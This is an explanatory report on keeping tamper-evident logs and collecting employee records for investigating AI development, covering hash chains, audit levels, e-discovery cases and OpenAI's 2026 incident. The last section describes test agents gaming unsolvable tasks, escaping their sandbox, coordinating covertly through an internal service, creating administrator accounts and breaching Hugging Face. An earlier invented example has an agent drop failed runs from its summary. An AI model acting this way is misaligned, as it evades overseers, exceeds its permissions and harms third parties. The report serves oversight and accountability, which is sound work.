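h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function, such as SHA-256, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each hash takes the previous one as input, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

A toy version shows how this works. Give each entry a code number. To get its hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the code number and keep the last two digits. The starting value is 0. Now suppose that someone changes entry 3 to hide the fact that the agent deleted a file:

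| Entry | Code number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run starts | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent opens the task | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| 3. Agent deletes a file (changed to "reads a file") | 8 (changed to 9) | 11 | 12 |
| 4. Agent submits its answer | 30 | 7 | 14 |
| 5. Run ends | 71 | 20 | 69 |

The change alters the hash of entry 3 and every hash after it. Anyone who kept the original final hash, 20, can recompute the chain, get 69 and know that the log has changed. The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only a hundred possible results. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

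Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by altering or deleting an entry at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the tampering at nine of them. It missed changes to the final entry because each entry in their design stores the hash of the one before it, and no later entry yet existed to store the hash of the last.

They closed this gap by grouping entries into batches and computing a single hash for each batch. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, also lets a company prove that an entry belongs to a batch without revealing the other entries. For a batch of 128 entries, the company would reveal only that entry and seven hashes.

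A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the logger never recorded. If the agent copied the file by a route that the logger didn't cover, all the hashes would still be correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not aim to guarantee a complete log. They suggest remote attestation as a partial remedy but have not built it. Protected hardware would sign evidence of which software is running, so an outsider could check that the program handling tool requests is an unmodified version that records them. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but some routes could remain outside the protected part of the system.

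A company, or anyone else who controls the store, can also change entry 3, recompute the last three hashes and delete the originals. The new chain ends in 69 and is entirely consistent. Bindschaedler and colleagues replaced part of a log's history in this way from ten different starting points. Checking the chain and the batches detected none of the replacements, but comparing the logs with hashes the researchers had already stored elsewhere detected all ten.

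### Outside deposits and signed statements

To keep anyone from rebuilding the log undetected, a company can regularly give its latest hash to an outside party. The recipient can't read the records from the hash, so confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse. The recipient might be an auditor, a timestamping service that signs a statement of what it received and when, a transparency log (a public list that anyone can check for changes), or a blockchain.

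Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain because people in a dispute can use it without having agreed beforehand whom to trust. This could help two companies whose AI agents had caused damage together. A developer and its regulator can agree on a trusted recipient in advance, so a timestamping service or an auditor would probably be enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that these may be cheaper and simpler in such cases, but they did not test either against the blockchain. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for purely internal audits.

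The interval between deposits determines how much history the company can still rewrite. At one event per second, the company can rewrite about 17 minutes of history if it makes a deposit every 1,000 events, or 100 seconds if it makes one every 100 events. Depositing every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network. Recording each event took a median of 48 microseconds, far less than most tool calls take. A company might also delay a deposit while it edits the log, so the recipient should expect hashes on a fixed schedule and ask about any that arrive late.

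A deposited hash doesn't preserve the records themselves, so if the company loses them, the hash shows only that some record existed. If an attacker takes over the machine that writes the records, the hash can still expose changes to earlier entries, but it can't make new ones trustworthy.

A signed attestation is a digitally signed statement that links a result to the records behind it. In *Agentic process evidence*, each attestation identifies an outcome, such as a code change, and lists the session logs that led to it, with a hash of each log. It also names the owner and any human reviewers.

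A developer could do the same for a safety test. If it signed a list of all 200 attempts when it announced a 12% success rate, it could not later present a favorable 150 as the full set. But it could leave attempts out of the original list. *Agentic process evidence* acknowledges that a signature does not prove that every session is included or that the signed statement is true, and does not stop anyone from deleting the logs. The paper describes a design rather than results from its use, and its authors work at JFrog, a software company.

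### Systems that nobody connected

Central logging covers only the systems that send it records, and research systems are easy to leave out because staff set them up quickly and change them often. OpenAI says that before its July 2026 incident, its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. A team that leaves a system out of its monitoring may well leave it out of its logging too. OpenAI is now establishing a common monitoring baseline across its research environments, covering networks, user accounts and the systems that control them.

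The best way to find unlogged runs is to compare the central store with records from an independent source. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power and checking that against the runs it has declared. If a cluster of chips was busy for 10,000 hours and the logged runs account for 9,400, someone has to explain the other 600. This is difficult to do well, and a small unlogged run could easily fall within the margin of error.

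Developers can also refuse to release anything that lacks a log. *Agentic process evidence* proposes a gate that blocks a code change if its evidence is missing. On GitHub, a popular service for storing and reviewing code, a required check that is skipped counts as satisfied, so the gate has to report a failure rather than be skipped. To detect systems that have stopped sending records, a developer can regularly generate a harmless test event and confirm that it reaches the store. Such a test might have revealed OpenAI's missing audit-log setting before a customer found it.

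### Sampling and truncation

Engineers often set logging software to keep only a sample of events and truncate long ones. This may be fine for measuring how fast a website responds, but it is a poor way to record agents, because the harm often comes from a sequence of actions that each look ordinary. If the software keeps a random 10% of events, it has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping every action in a sequence of six.

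If a developer has to sample, it should therefore keep or drop whole runs. For training and safety tests, it can usually keep the text of every run.

Truncation can remove the most useful part of an entry. Suppose a program prints 400,000 characters and then an error message. A logger that keeps only the first 10,000 characters would lose the error. A better design puts the full output in cheaper storage and keeps its location, length and hash in the main log. If the software has to cut something, it should record how much it removed, so that nobody mistakes the fragment for the full output.

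### Shared credentials

A log may record an action in full without showing who took it. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, so nobody could tell from the credential alone which workload had made a request. In July 2026, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads as part of its security repairs.

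The remedy is to give each run its own short-lived credential, linked to the run's identifier. When an agent acts on behalf of an employee, the log should record both. When one agent gives a task to another, Bindschaedler and colleagues record a link to the original request in the first agent's log. For work that crosses company boundaries, they also recommend a signed token that specifies how much authority the second agent received. Without the token, the second agent's log might show that it had permission but not whether the first agent was entitled to grant it.

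### Activity on outside services

The developer's logs usually don't cover what happens on another organisation's system. If the agent in the opening example sends a file to a website, the developer may know that the file was sent but not who downloaded it. During its 2026 incident, OpenAI found that agents had stored material in a user's account on another organisation's service. OpenAI's logs could show requests to that account, but the service would hold the fuller record of activity there.

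Ezell and colleagues point out smaller gaps of the same kind. If an agent uses a web browser, its activity log might consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the agent or the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The researchers recommend that developers record how the agent gained access to a tool, and the tool's state (such as the contents of a shopping basket) before, during and after the agent uses it.

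A developer can capture much of this by sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy (an intermediary server) that keeps complete requests and responses. The developer depends on other organizations' records for the rest. Contracts with regular suppliers and evaluators can require them to preserve logs after an incident. If a service has no such contract, the developer should immediately ask it to preserve its records before they expire.

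Sometimes the customer has the missing information. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users for details such as the permissions they gave an agent and the software installed on their computers. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention, and suggest limiting who can get it.

### Records that nobody can find

Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and tried to find the safety check that had applied to one destructive command. A text search of plain logs returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct, while a search of labelled fields returned only the correct entry.

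The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with very basic logs, so a good commercial system would probably do better than one in 79. But false matches become a serious problem in an archive on the scale of OpenAI's 50-petabyte review in 2026.

The developer has to define the fields before the run, because adding them afterwards means working out from raw text what each entry was. It should also rehearse, for example by having someone from outside the team try to reconstruct an old run within two days, the EU's deadline for reporting the most severe incidents. If they fail, the developer can improve the index before a real investigation.

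### Missing reasons for human decisions

A log can show when a manager approved a release, but the reasons will be missing unless somebody writes them down.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a record that staff begin before they act on a decision. It covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff add the outcome later. The proposal applies to releases and to earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. These choices may have largely settled the release decision by the time a model is ready.

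Timing matters because people can easily produce good reasons after a decision. The paper warns that if staff log a challenge only after the decision, the record shows that someone heard the objection but not that it could have changed anything. A logging system can block an approval until the form is complete, and a hash lodged outside the company can show when staff completed it.

This remedy is weaker than the others. A busy manager can type "reviewed, no concerns" in the box, and the software will accept it. People may also write more cautiously when they know that an auditor will read the form. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes that only an outside supervisor see the names of those who objected, so that junior staff could object without being penalized.

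### What auditors need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, each giving auditors more access than the last. Its January 2026 estimates of when each level might be feasible assume heavy investment for the upper two.

| Level of assurance | Typical records and access, in addition to those at lower levels | Estimated to be feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Outputs and reasoning from several versions of a model; the company's written statements about training | Already |
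| 2. Moderate | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, release decisions and past incidents | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; training data; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, made with openly published and formally verified software | Possibly late 2027 |

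The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the second level, auditors can detect when a company reports only its best test results, but they must assume the logs they sample are representative. They probably could not detect a hidden training run or determined deception. A hash chain therefore adds little to an audit at that level if the company chooses which logs to hand over.

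For the highest levels, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several safeguards against selective disclosure, including random samples of logs. Sampling works best if the company has already lodged a hash of its complete list of runs. The auditor can check the list against the hash, pick runs from it at random and ask for their transcripts. If the company had deleted 2% of the transcripts, a sample of 150 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with its transcript missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

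After an incident, investigators need more detail about fewer runs. Ezell and colleagues want developers to have complete logs ready for investigators, along with a history of changes to the model and its surrounding software. In severe cases, investigators might also need to recreate what happened using the same version of the model in the same environment. The developer therefore has to keep old versions working, which is harder than storing text records.

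Companies worry that auditors could leak what they see. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, secure rooms, and time limits with monitoring. They cite OpenAI, which gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, limited access to the reasoning of two models for a fixed period.

*Who Can Say No?* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. With that access, evaluators could search for records themselves instead of waiting for the company to choose them. But *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists approval emails, request tickets and discussions of escalated problems among the records auditors may need, and many of these may never reach a central log.

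## How collection from individual employees works and what it misses

Custodial collection gathers records, such as emails about an approval or an ignored warning, from the people who hold them. Lawyers developed it for lawsuits, but a company investigating its own failed safety test would follow much the same steps.

### From the question to the search

Suppose a newly released model gives dangerous answers, and an investigator wants to know whether staff had seen signs of this beforehand. Asking what went wrong with the model could involve every mailbox in the company, so the investigator first narrows the question to a period, an event and some idea of who was involved. For example, the investigator might ask who knew before 1 June that the model had failed the pathogen test, and what they did about it.

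The next step is to choose custodians. The obvious choices are the people who ran the test, received the results or approved the release, but a short list can miss many conversations. If the investigator picks ten people from a department of 60, those ten take part in only about 31% of the possible one-to-one conversations. Twenty custodians would take part in about 56%. The real figures should be higher because investigators pick people who were closely involved, but it still helps to ask each custodian who else to approach.

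Interviews with custodians also establish where they work. Arnold & Porter's *Custodian Interviews* (2025) recommends noting every data source the person uses, how long each one keeps its contents, and any other custodians or storage places they mention. People don't always follow company policy. A guide in the National Law Review describes an IT department that believes all email is on the server when some employees keep messages on their desktops. Interviews can save work too. If nine out of ten custodians say a project's files were in one shared folder, the investigator can check this and then reasonably skip the other folders.

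The legal hold is a written notice to custodians that lists the subjects, dates and kinds of record it covers. Because the interviews may take weeks, the notice should go out before them, even though the list of recipients will probably be too long. Technical staff should suspend automatic deletion at the same time, centrally where they can, because the notice doesn't change the settings on anyone's phone.

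Then comes the copying, which differs by source:

| Source | What to copy | What a partial copy could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The whole mailbox, with attachments | Who else received a message, and when |
| Chat | Entire conversations, with edits and reactions | Context, such as a thumbs-up that was a manager's only reply |
| Notebooks | Saved versions of digital notebooks with their outputs; scans of paper pages | Earlier results that a later run overwrote |
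| Laptops | An image, which is a copy of the whole disk | Scripts, local test results and traces of deleted files |
| AI-assistant sessions | Prompts, replies, attached files and activity logs | What the employee asked before getting the answer they kept |

AI-assistant sessions are the newest of these sources and probably the easiest to overlook, but they can be important evidence. According to the National Law Review, a Delaware court repeatedly cited a chief executive's ChatGPT conversations in deciding a case against Krafton, a video-game company. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) advises companies to ask custodians which tools they use, turn off automatic deletion and export the histories. Employees should not edit the sessions or copy out selected parts, and should disclose any personal accounts.

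Whoever copies the material starts a chain of custody, a record of who held each item, when they had it and what they did with it. They also hash each copy at the start so that later changes can be detected, but hashing can't detect any edits an employee made to the original before it was copied.

Finally, the investigator searches the copies, usually by keyword and date. Engineers are more likely to write "it did the thing again" than "the model failed the pathogen evaluation", and a keyword search would probably miss the first message. Investigators can estimate how much they missed by reading a random sample of the messages that the search did not return. Suppose a search returns 4,000 of 200,000 messages, and 800 of those returned are relevant. The investigator then reads 1,500 of the other 196,000 and finds three more relevant messages. That suggests the search missed about 390 relevant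 messages and found roughly two-thirds of the total. Because this estimate is based on only three messages, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

### Who does the copying, and what belongs to nobody

The cheapest approach is self-collection, in which employees search their own files and send whatever seems relevant. The law firm Troutman warns that relying too heavily on it can produce a lot of irrelevant material and miss key information. An employee may not know what the investigation is about, may forget a folder, or may have a reason to leave something out. Forwarding a message or copying a file can also change its dates and erase other details.

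Specialists copy whole sources and select from them afterwards, which is slower and more expensive than self-collection and exposes more of the employee's private material. Self-collection is probably good enough when an engineer hands over a notebook to help fix a bug, but clearly not when the dispute is over whether that engineer hid a bad result. A reasonable middle course is for employees to say where the relevant material is and for specialists to copy it.

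Some records don't belong to any one person. Lawyers call shared drives, code repositories, experiment trackers and databases "non-custodial" sources and list them separately, because a collection organised by people can easily leave them out. If an investigator copies ten employees' laptops, the experiment tracker they all used may not be on any of them. Investigators can interview the shared system's administrator, who can explain what it stores and export records by date or by run. A central log store is also a non-custodial source, so a thorough collection for a lawsuit would already include it along with employees' own records, provided that somebody had listed it.

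### What employees' files can add

Employees' files often contain test results that were never officially recorded. A researcher might try 20 prompts, get three alarming answers and paste them into a chat. The test would not appear on a dashboard because nobody had registered it. Experiments outside the main pipeline leave similar traces, such as a script on a laptop or a bill for a rented server.

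Courts may treat unofficial results as relevant even when they don't help the side that produced them. According to an article in the National Law Review, a California court found in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024 that one party's AI test results that did not support its own claims were relevant to the other side's defence. A developer that hands over only the tests it relied on for its release could face the argument that its other tests are relevant too.

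Employees' messages can also show what people thought before they knew the outcome. After an incident, many people remember having had doubts. Messages from the week before the release can show who raised them, with whom, and what answer they got. If a safety lead asked for another week of testing and a product manager refused, the central log might show only the date testing ended.

Messages can be misleading because people joke, exaggerate and complain about decisions they half agree with. For example, an engineer who wrote "this thing is going to kill us all" may have been talking about the workload. A worrying result from a quick experiment may also be wrong. Investigators should check factual claims in messages against the logs where they can.

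### When employees decide which messages to keep

Collecting messages from individual employees depends on those messages still existing when the investigator arrives. Google's handling of its internal chats shows the risk of leaving preservation to employees. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing antitrust claims in California over Google's app store, ruled that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence. Its software deleted many chats after 24 hours unless someone turned on the conversation's history. Google could have turned history on for every employee under the legal hold. Instead it told them to preserve relevant chats, left the setting to each of them, and did not monitor what they did.

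Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He ordered it to pay some of the other side's legal costs, and jurors later heard that they could infer the missing chats were unfavourable to Google. 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* quotes him calling the failure "deeply troubling".

Even honest employees would have struggled under this system, because each time a conversation might matter to a lawsuit, they had to recognise that and change the setting within a day. Someone who remembered four times out of five would still have lost a fifth of the relevant chats. Embarrassing conversations would probably have been overrepresented among the lost chats, since those are the ones people have most reason to leave the history off for.

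On 26 January 2024, the US Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, announced new wording for their standard demands for evidence. Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies’ Preservation Obligations* (2024) says the change reflected the agencies' concern that companies were not preserving or producing certain kinds of documents. The wording now explicitly covers collaboration tools and disappearing messages. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties’ Preservation Obligations* gives Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples and warns that companies that fail to hand over such messages may face obstruction of justice charges.

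The agencies described the update as reinforcing an existing duty. It makes it much harder for a company to claim ignorance, but a demand usually arrives only once an investigation is under way, and it can't recover messages that software has already deleted. The update does not name AI tools, although the National Law Review suggests that its reasoning may shape what agencies expect for AI records.

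In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of a more deliberate version of the same problem. X and xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas the previous August, claiming that integrating ChatGPT into the iPhone unfairly shut out competitors such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. OpenAI's brief relied on a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and that Musk set his messages to disappear within a week. The former officer did not recall being told to preserve documents, although xAI was already in another lawsuit against OpenAI.

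The witness now works for OpenAI and was at xAI only between April and July 2025, so these allegations warrant some caution. Some messages evidently survived, because X and xAI told the court in May that they were still producing texts and messages from XChat, X's own messaging service. But according to the statement, executives set more sensitive messages to disappear sooner, which should worry any investigator.

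### Accounts and people left off the list

A company can preserve everything in its own systems and still miss records of work done elsewhere. OpenAI wanted X and xAI to search Musk's texts, XChat messages, and email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. X and xAI replied that they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX and did not control those email accounts. On 13 May, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas sided with OpenAI in an *Order* (2026). Magistrate Judge Hal Ray reasoned that an executive's outside accounts are under a company's control if the executive uses them for that company's business.

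District Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order on 2 June (date from AppleInsider's *Elon Musk's SpaceX, Tesla email accounts must be handed over*). 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes Pittman's main evidence, that xAI's chief financial officer had sent the company's financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address. Those emails revealed an account that a search of Musk's xAI mailbox alone might have missed. If the officer had used disappearing messages, OpenAI might have had no way to show that the SpaceX account mattered.

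The ruling concerns someone who runs several companies, and it might not extend to an engineer's private accounts. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI argued that it had no control over its employees' direct messages on X because California law forbids employers to request access to workers' social media. SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang* reports that the court nevertheless ordered the production of employees' direct messages. An interviewer should therefore ask about personal accounts, even if the company then needs legal advice on collecting from them.

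The Texas court also had to decide whose files Apple should search. In general, the company that holds the records chooses the custodians. An opponent who wants another one has to show that the person is likely to have unique, relevant evidence, and for a senior executive it helps to show that they were a key decision-maker. On this basis the court added Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, but refused to add its chief executive, Tim Cook. (X and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, have since resolved their claims against Apple, while the case against OpenAI continues, as Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reports.)

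This test keeps companies from having to search every mailbox, but it requires an outsider to argue that a mailbox contains something unique without being able to open it. People whose names appear in many documents are easier to justify as custodians than people who made important decisions by phone. An internal investigator can ask employees directly, which is one reason for a company to investigate thoroughly before anyone sues.

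### Former staff, shared accounts and agents

AI researchers often move between competing companies, and their knowledge of an old test may leave with them. In the Texas case, xAI asked for Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, as a custodian. Leike had left for Anthropic in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas asked OpenAI for its objections in January 2026, in an earlier *Order* (2026), and refused xAI's request in early February. According to 9to5Mac, the court cited Leike's departure date and lack of involvement in the Apple project.

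That seems right for an antitrust case about the iPhone. In a case about whether OpenAI had ignored safety warnings in early 2024, a former head of alignment would be an obvious custodian. But by the time the case began, a company might have closed that person's accounts and given their laptop to someone else.

Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit against OpenAI shows what a departing employee's computer can hold. Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 and kept using an Apple-issued MacBook, which OpenAI handed over shortly before Apple's filing of 31 August. Apple says the laptop contained instructions from Liu to a colleague on destroying evidence (Claims Journal, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*, 2026). Apple also claims that Liu wiped an Apple-owned computer before returning it (Moreno, *Apple Says Ex-Worker Took 33 Files, Wiped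 Mac For OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI says that the engineer opened Apple's files to help former colleagues there and that the files were irrelevant to work at OpenAI. It also blames Apple's "sloppy procedures" for departing staff. *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026) reports that on 13 October a judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents faster and called Apple's concerns about preservation "well-taken". That is not a finding that anyone destroyed evidence. Whichever side is right, Apple would have been better off collecting the laptop on the engineer's last day.

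A developer can reduce this risk by having someone else copy a departing employee's work files before the account closes. A short exit interview could cover where the employee's notes are, which experiments they ran outside the usual systems, and what they were worried about. The developer does not need to keep all of this for long, but it should check for legal holds before it reuses the employee's laptop.

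Collection from individual employees can also miss shared accounts. If six people use one login for a test server and a seventh sometimes borrows it, they may all fail to mention the account because it isn't in anyone's name, and the hold notice may not reach whoever manages it. If the investigator does find the account, interviews, building-access records and the addresses of the computers involved can help show who was typing, though people are unlikely to remember clearly who ran which command several months earlier. The company should name someone responsible for each shared account and list the account as a separate source.

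Custodial collection works worst for autonomous agents. An agent might write a test, run it 300 times, drop the failures and draft the summary that managers read. An interviewer cannot rely on its memory of the work, and nobody can hold it to a preservation notice. Its prompts, working files and messages to other agents may be in a cloud workspace that the software deletes when the task ends. An investigator who copies the mailbox of the employee who started the agent might find only a one-line request for a summary and the summary sent an hour later.

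Agents also make employees' records harder to interpret. If an agent can send messages from an employee's account, a message from that account doesn't prove that the employee wrote it or even read it. Investigators need to treat the agent's sessions as a non-custodial source and use the logs to separate its messages from the employee's. They also need a named person to interview about what the agent was supposed to do and how carefully anyone checked its work.

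### One release decision, eight records

An invented example shows how much of a decision each method would recover. Before releasing a model, a company tests it on 400 dangerous requests. Its rules allow a release if the model complies with no more than 2% of the requests, and the dashboard shows that it complied with four, or 1.0%. Two days before the test, someone had shortened the time limit for each answer, and the scorer counted unfinished answers as refusals.

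A researcher finds this odd and repeats the test from a laptop, using the old time limit and a script written by a coding assistant. The model complies with 14 requests, or 3.5%. The researcher tells a colleague about the result in a private message. The employee who designed the test has left, but had explained in their notes that the old limit was long because the most harmful answers took the most time. The head of research hears about the new result in a corridor and decides to go ahead anyway.

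| Record | Central logging | Custodial collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rollout logs from training | Yes | No, apart from extracts that someone saved |
| 2. Dashboard scores | Yes, if the store keeps old values | Partly, in screenshots and reports |
| 3. Change to the time limit | Yes, with the time and the account used | Partly, if someone wrote down the reason |
| 4. Re-run from the laptop | Partly: the requests to the model, but not the script or the result | Yes, if someone copies the laptop in time |
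| 5. Private message about the re-run | No | Yes, unless the app has deleted it |
| 6. Coding-assistant session | Partly, if the researcher used a company account | Yes, if the researcher discloses it and the history survives |
| 7. Former employee's notes | Partly, if some were on a shared system | Only if the company kept the files |
| 8. Oral decision | No | No, although interviews may recover people's memories of it |

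Central logging recovers the first three records. Collection from individual employees recovers the next three if the investigator acts quickly enough. Whether the former employee's notes can be recovered depends on what the company did when that person left. Neither method reliably captures the conversation in the corridor.

An investigator who had only the logs would see that the model passed its test and that a setting was changed in a way that looked routine. The logs might also include the requests from the laptop, but nothing would mark them as important. The employees' files alone would show that one researcher had got a worse result, but not whether that result was sound, because the researcher might have used the wrong model version or a faulty script.

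With both, the investigator can match the private message to the 400 requests the model received earlier that afternoon, confirm the version, and compare the answers. If the ten additional harmful answers all timed out in the official test, the shorter time limit probably explains the difference. The investigator would still have to ask the head of research what was said in the corridor, and the researcher might give a different account.

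### How to combine them

The example suggests that a company should run central logging all the time and collect from individuals when something goes wrong. Copying dozens of people's accounts for every release would cost too much and intrude on their privacy, and most of the material would never matter. Logging has to be on beforehand because it can't capture events that have already happened.

After an incident, investigators should first collect the records that will disappear soonest. If private messages are kept for a week, assistant histories for 30 days and tool logs for a year, investigators should start with the messages, even if the logs look more useful. A laptop that the IT department plans to wipe the next day should come before all three.

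The logs can then help investigators choose the custodians. They can interview the people whose accounts changed the time limit, opened the dashboard or sent 400 requests from a laptop. This is fairer than working down an organisation chart and more likely to reach the junior researcher who noticed the problem. The interviews will also reveal systems that the log store doesn't cover. An investigator who hears about a rented server should get its records and ask the infrastructure team to connect any similar machines to the log store.

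A company can also make several of the eight records easier to recover before anything goes wrong:

- Require staff to run safety tests, including informal ones, through a logged service that also stores the script and the result. It needs to be quick to use, or people will go around it.
- Keep work chats for a set period through a central setting that individual employees can't shorten, and ban disappearing messages for work.
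- Provide AI assistants through company accounts, so that sessions do not depend on an employee's personal settings.
- Give every agent a named owner and send its sessions to the central store.
- Copy departing employees' work files before closing their accounts.

If people know that the company keeps every chat, some of them will voice their doubts only in person, and oral decisions, which neither method captures, will become more common. A company could offset this a little by deleting ordinary social chats after a short period and by not punishing staff for what they wrote in good faith.

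A written note of an oral decision would help most if the head of research sent it the same day to the people who were present. In the example, the researcher could reply that the note left out the 3.5% result, and the investigator would no longer depend entirely on two people's memories of a conversation.

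## What OpenAI's 2026 investigation shows about kept records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

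OpenAI had not asked for any of this, but it had recorded much of it. It had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and the messages they left for one another. Staff had also seen warning signs nearly two months earlier. The case is a useful test of how much kept records can help, because OpenAI had far more of them than anyone had read.

### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which the company published on 26 August, gives times for dozens of events. These are the ones that matter most for the records:

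| Date (2026) | What record existed | Who saw it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Notes between agents on an internal service; training transcripts | An internal team, late in the month | Leaders of the July response did not know about the notes |
| 27 June | A security alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call responders | They traced it to the test and advised that the run could continue |
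| 4–5 July | An outage, a second alert, and signs that agents had taken over the service | Incident responders | They preserved the storage and rebuilt the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Transcripts and messages from the agents that attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at the time | The attack ran its course |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Security responders | They began stopping the tests that day |
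| 21 July | The first findings of the investigation | The public | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

The earliest known trace is a file that an agent wrote on 20 April to an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent used the service to ask its peers for a file missing from its task. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but over the following weeks they turned the service into a message board. By 26 May some were also reaching the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed signs of both around that time.

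In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. In August it was still reviewing how that had happened. Its statement about another case, in which agents edited a wiki, suggests one explanation. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", which it wrote up in publications such as system cards. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Someone who saw agents leaving each other notes in May might have considered it an interesting finding for a paper and seen no obvious reason to call the security team.

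That explanation doesn't work for the alert of 27 June, which security responders received and investigated. They established that agents taking ExploitGym were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. They don't seem to have discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. Responders found the evidence of that access on 5 July.

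By the time of the outage, two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board, and one of them worked in incident response. The leaders of the July response still didn't know about it. A searchable record of the June investigation might have been enough to inform them if it had included the name of the service. Anyone opening a new incident about the same service eight days later could then have found the earlier conclusion, who reached it, and why they let the test continue.

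OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary that they "should have". Fortune quoted the technical report's milder wording.

### The copy that nobody used in time

On 5 July responders took the damaged service offline and saved a copy of its storage before rebuilding it. The rebuild wiped the message board from the live system, and without the copy OpenAI might have lost most of the notes from before July. Investigators probably also used the copy to date the first file to 20 April.

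Preserving the notes did not stop agents from setting up a new message board on the rebuilt service by 8 July, the day after tests resumed. The responders were looking for signs of an intrusion. They found unauthorised accounts and changed settings, as they would expect from one, and closed the route to administrator access that they knew about. If they had read the notes, they would have learned what the agents were trying to do. Reading a few dozen before the restart would probably have been enough to see that agents in separate tests were working together.

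From 8 July, OpenAI was recording the attack as it developed. But its monitors of models' reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so they would be expected to do well on it. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not studied.

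### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that had carried out the breach, but didn't know that those agents were responsible.

The alert of 19 July came from separate actions by agents, which were by then interfering with OpenAI's own research systems. A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. At first nobody had reason to connect this activity with Hugging Face.

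OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing their records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face had also come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might well have identified OpenAI without the alert.

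Responders then had to stop the agents without destroying the evidence. They disabled 311 message repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. Each step can erase traces, so copying the material first matters. OpenAI copied the files in the outside account before removing them.

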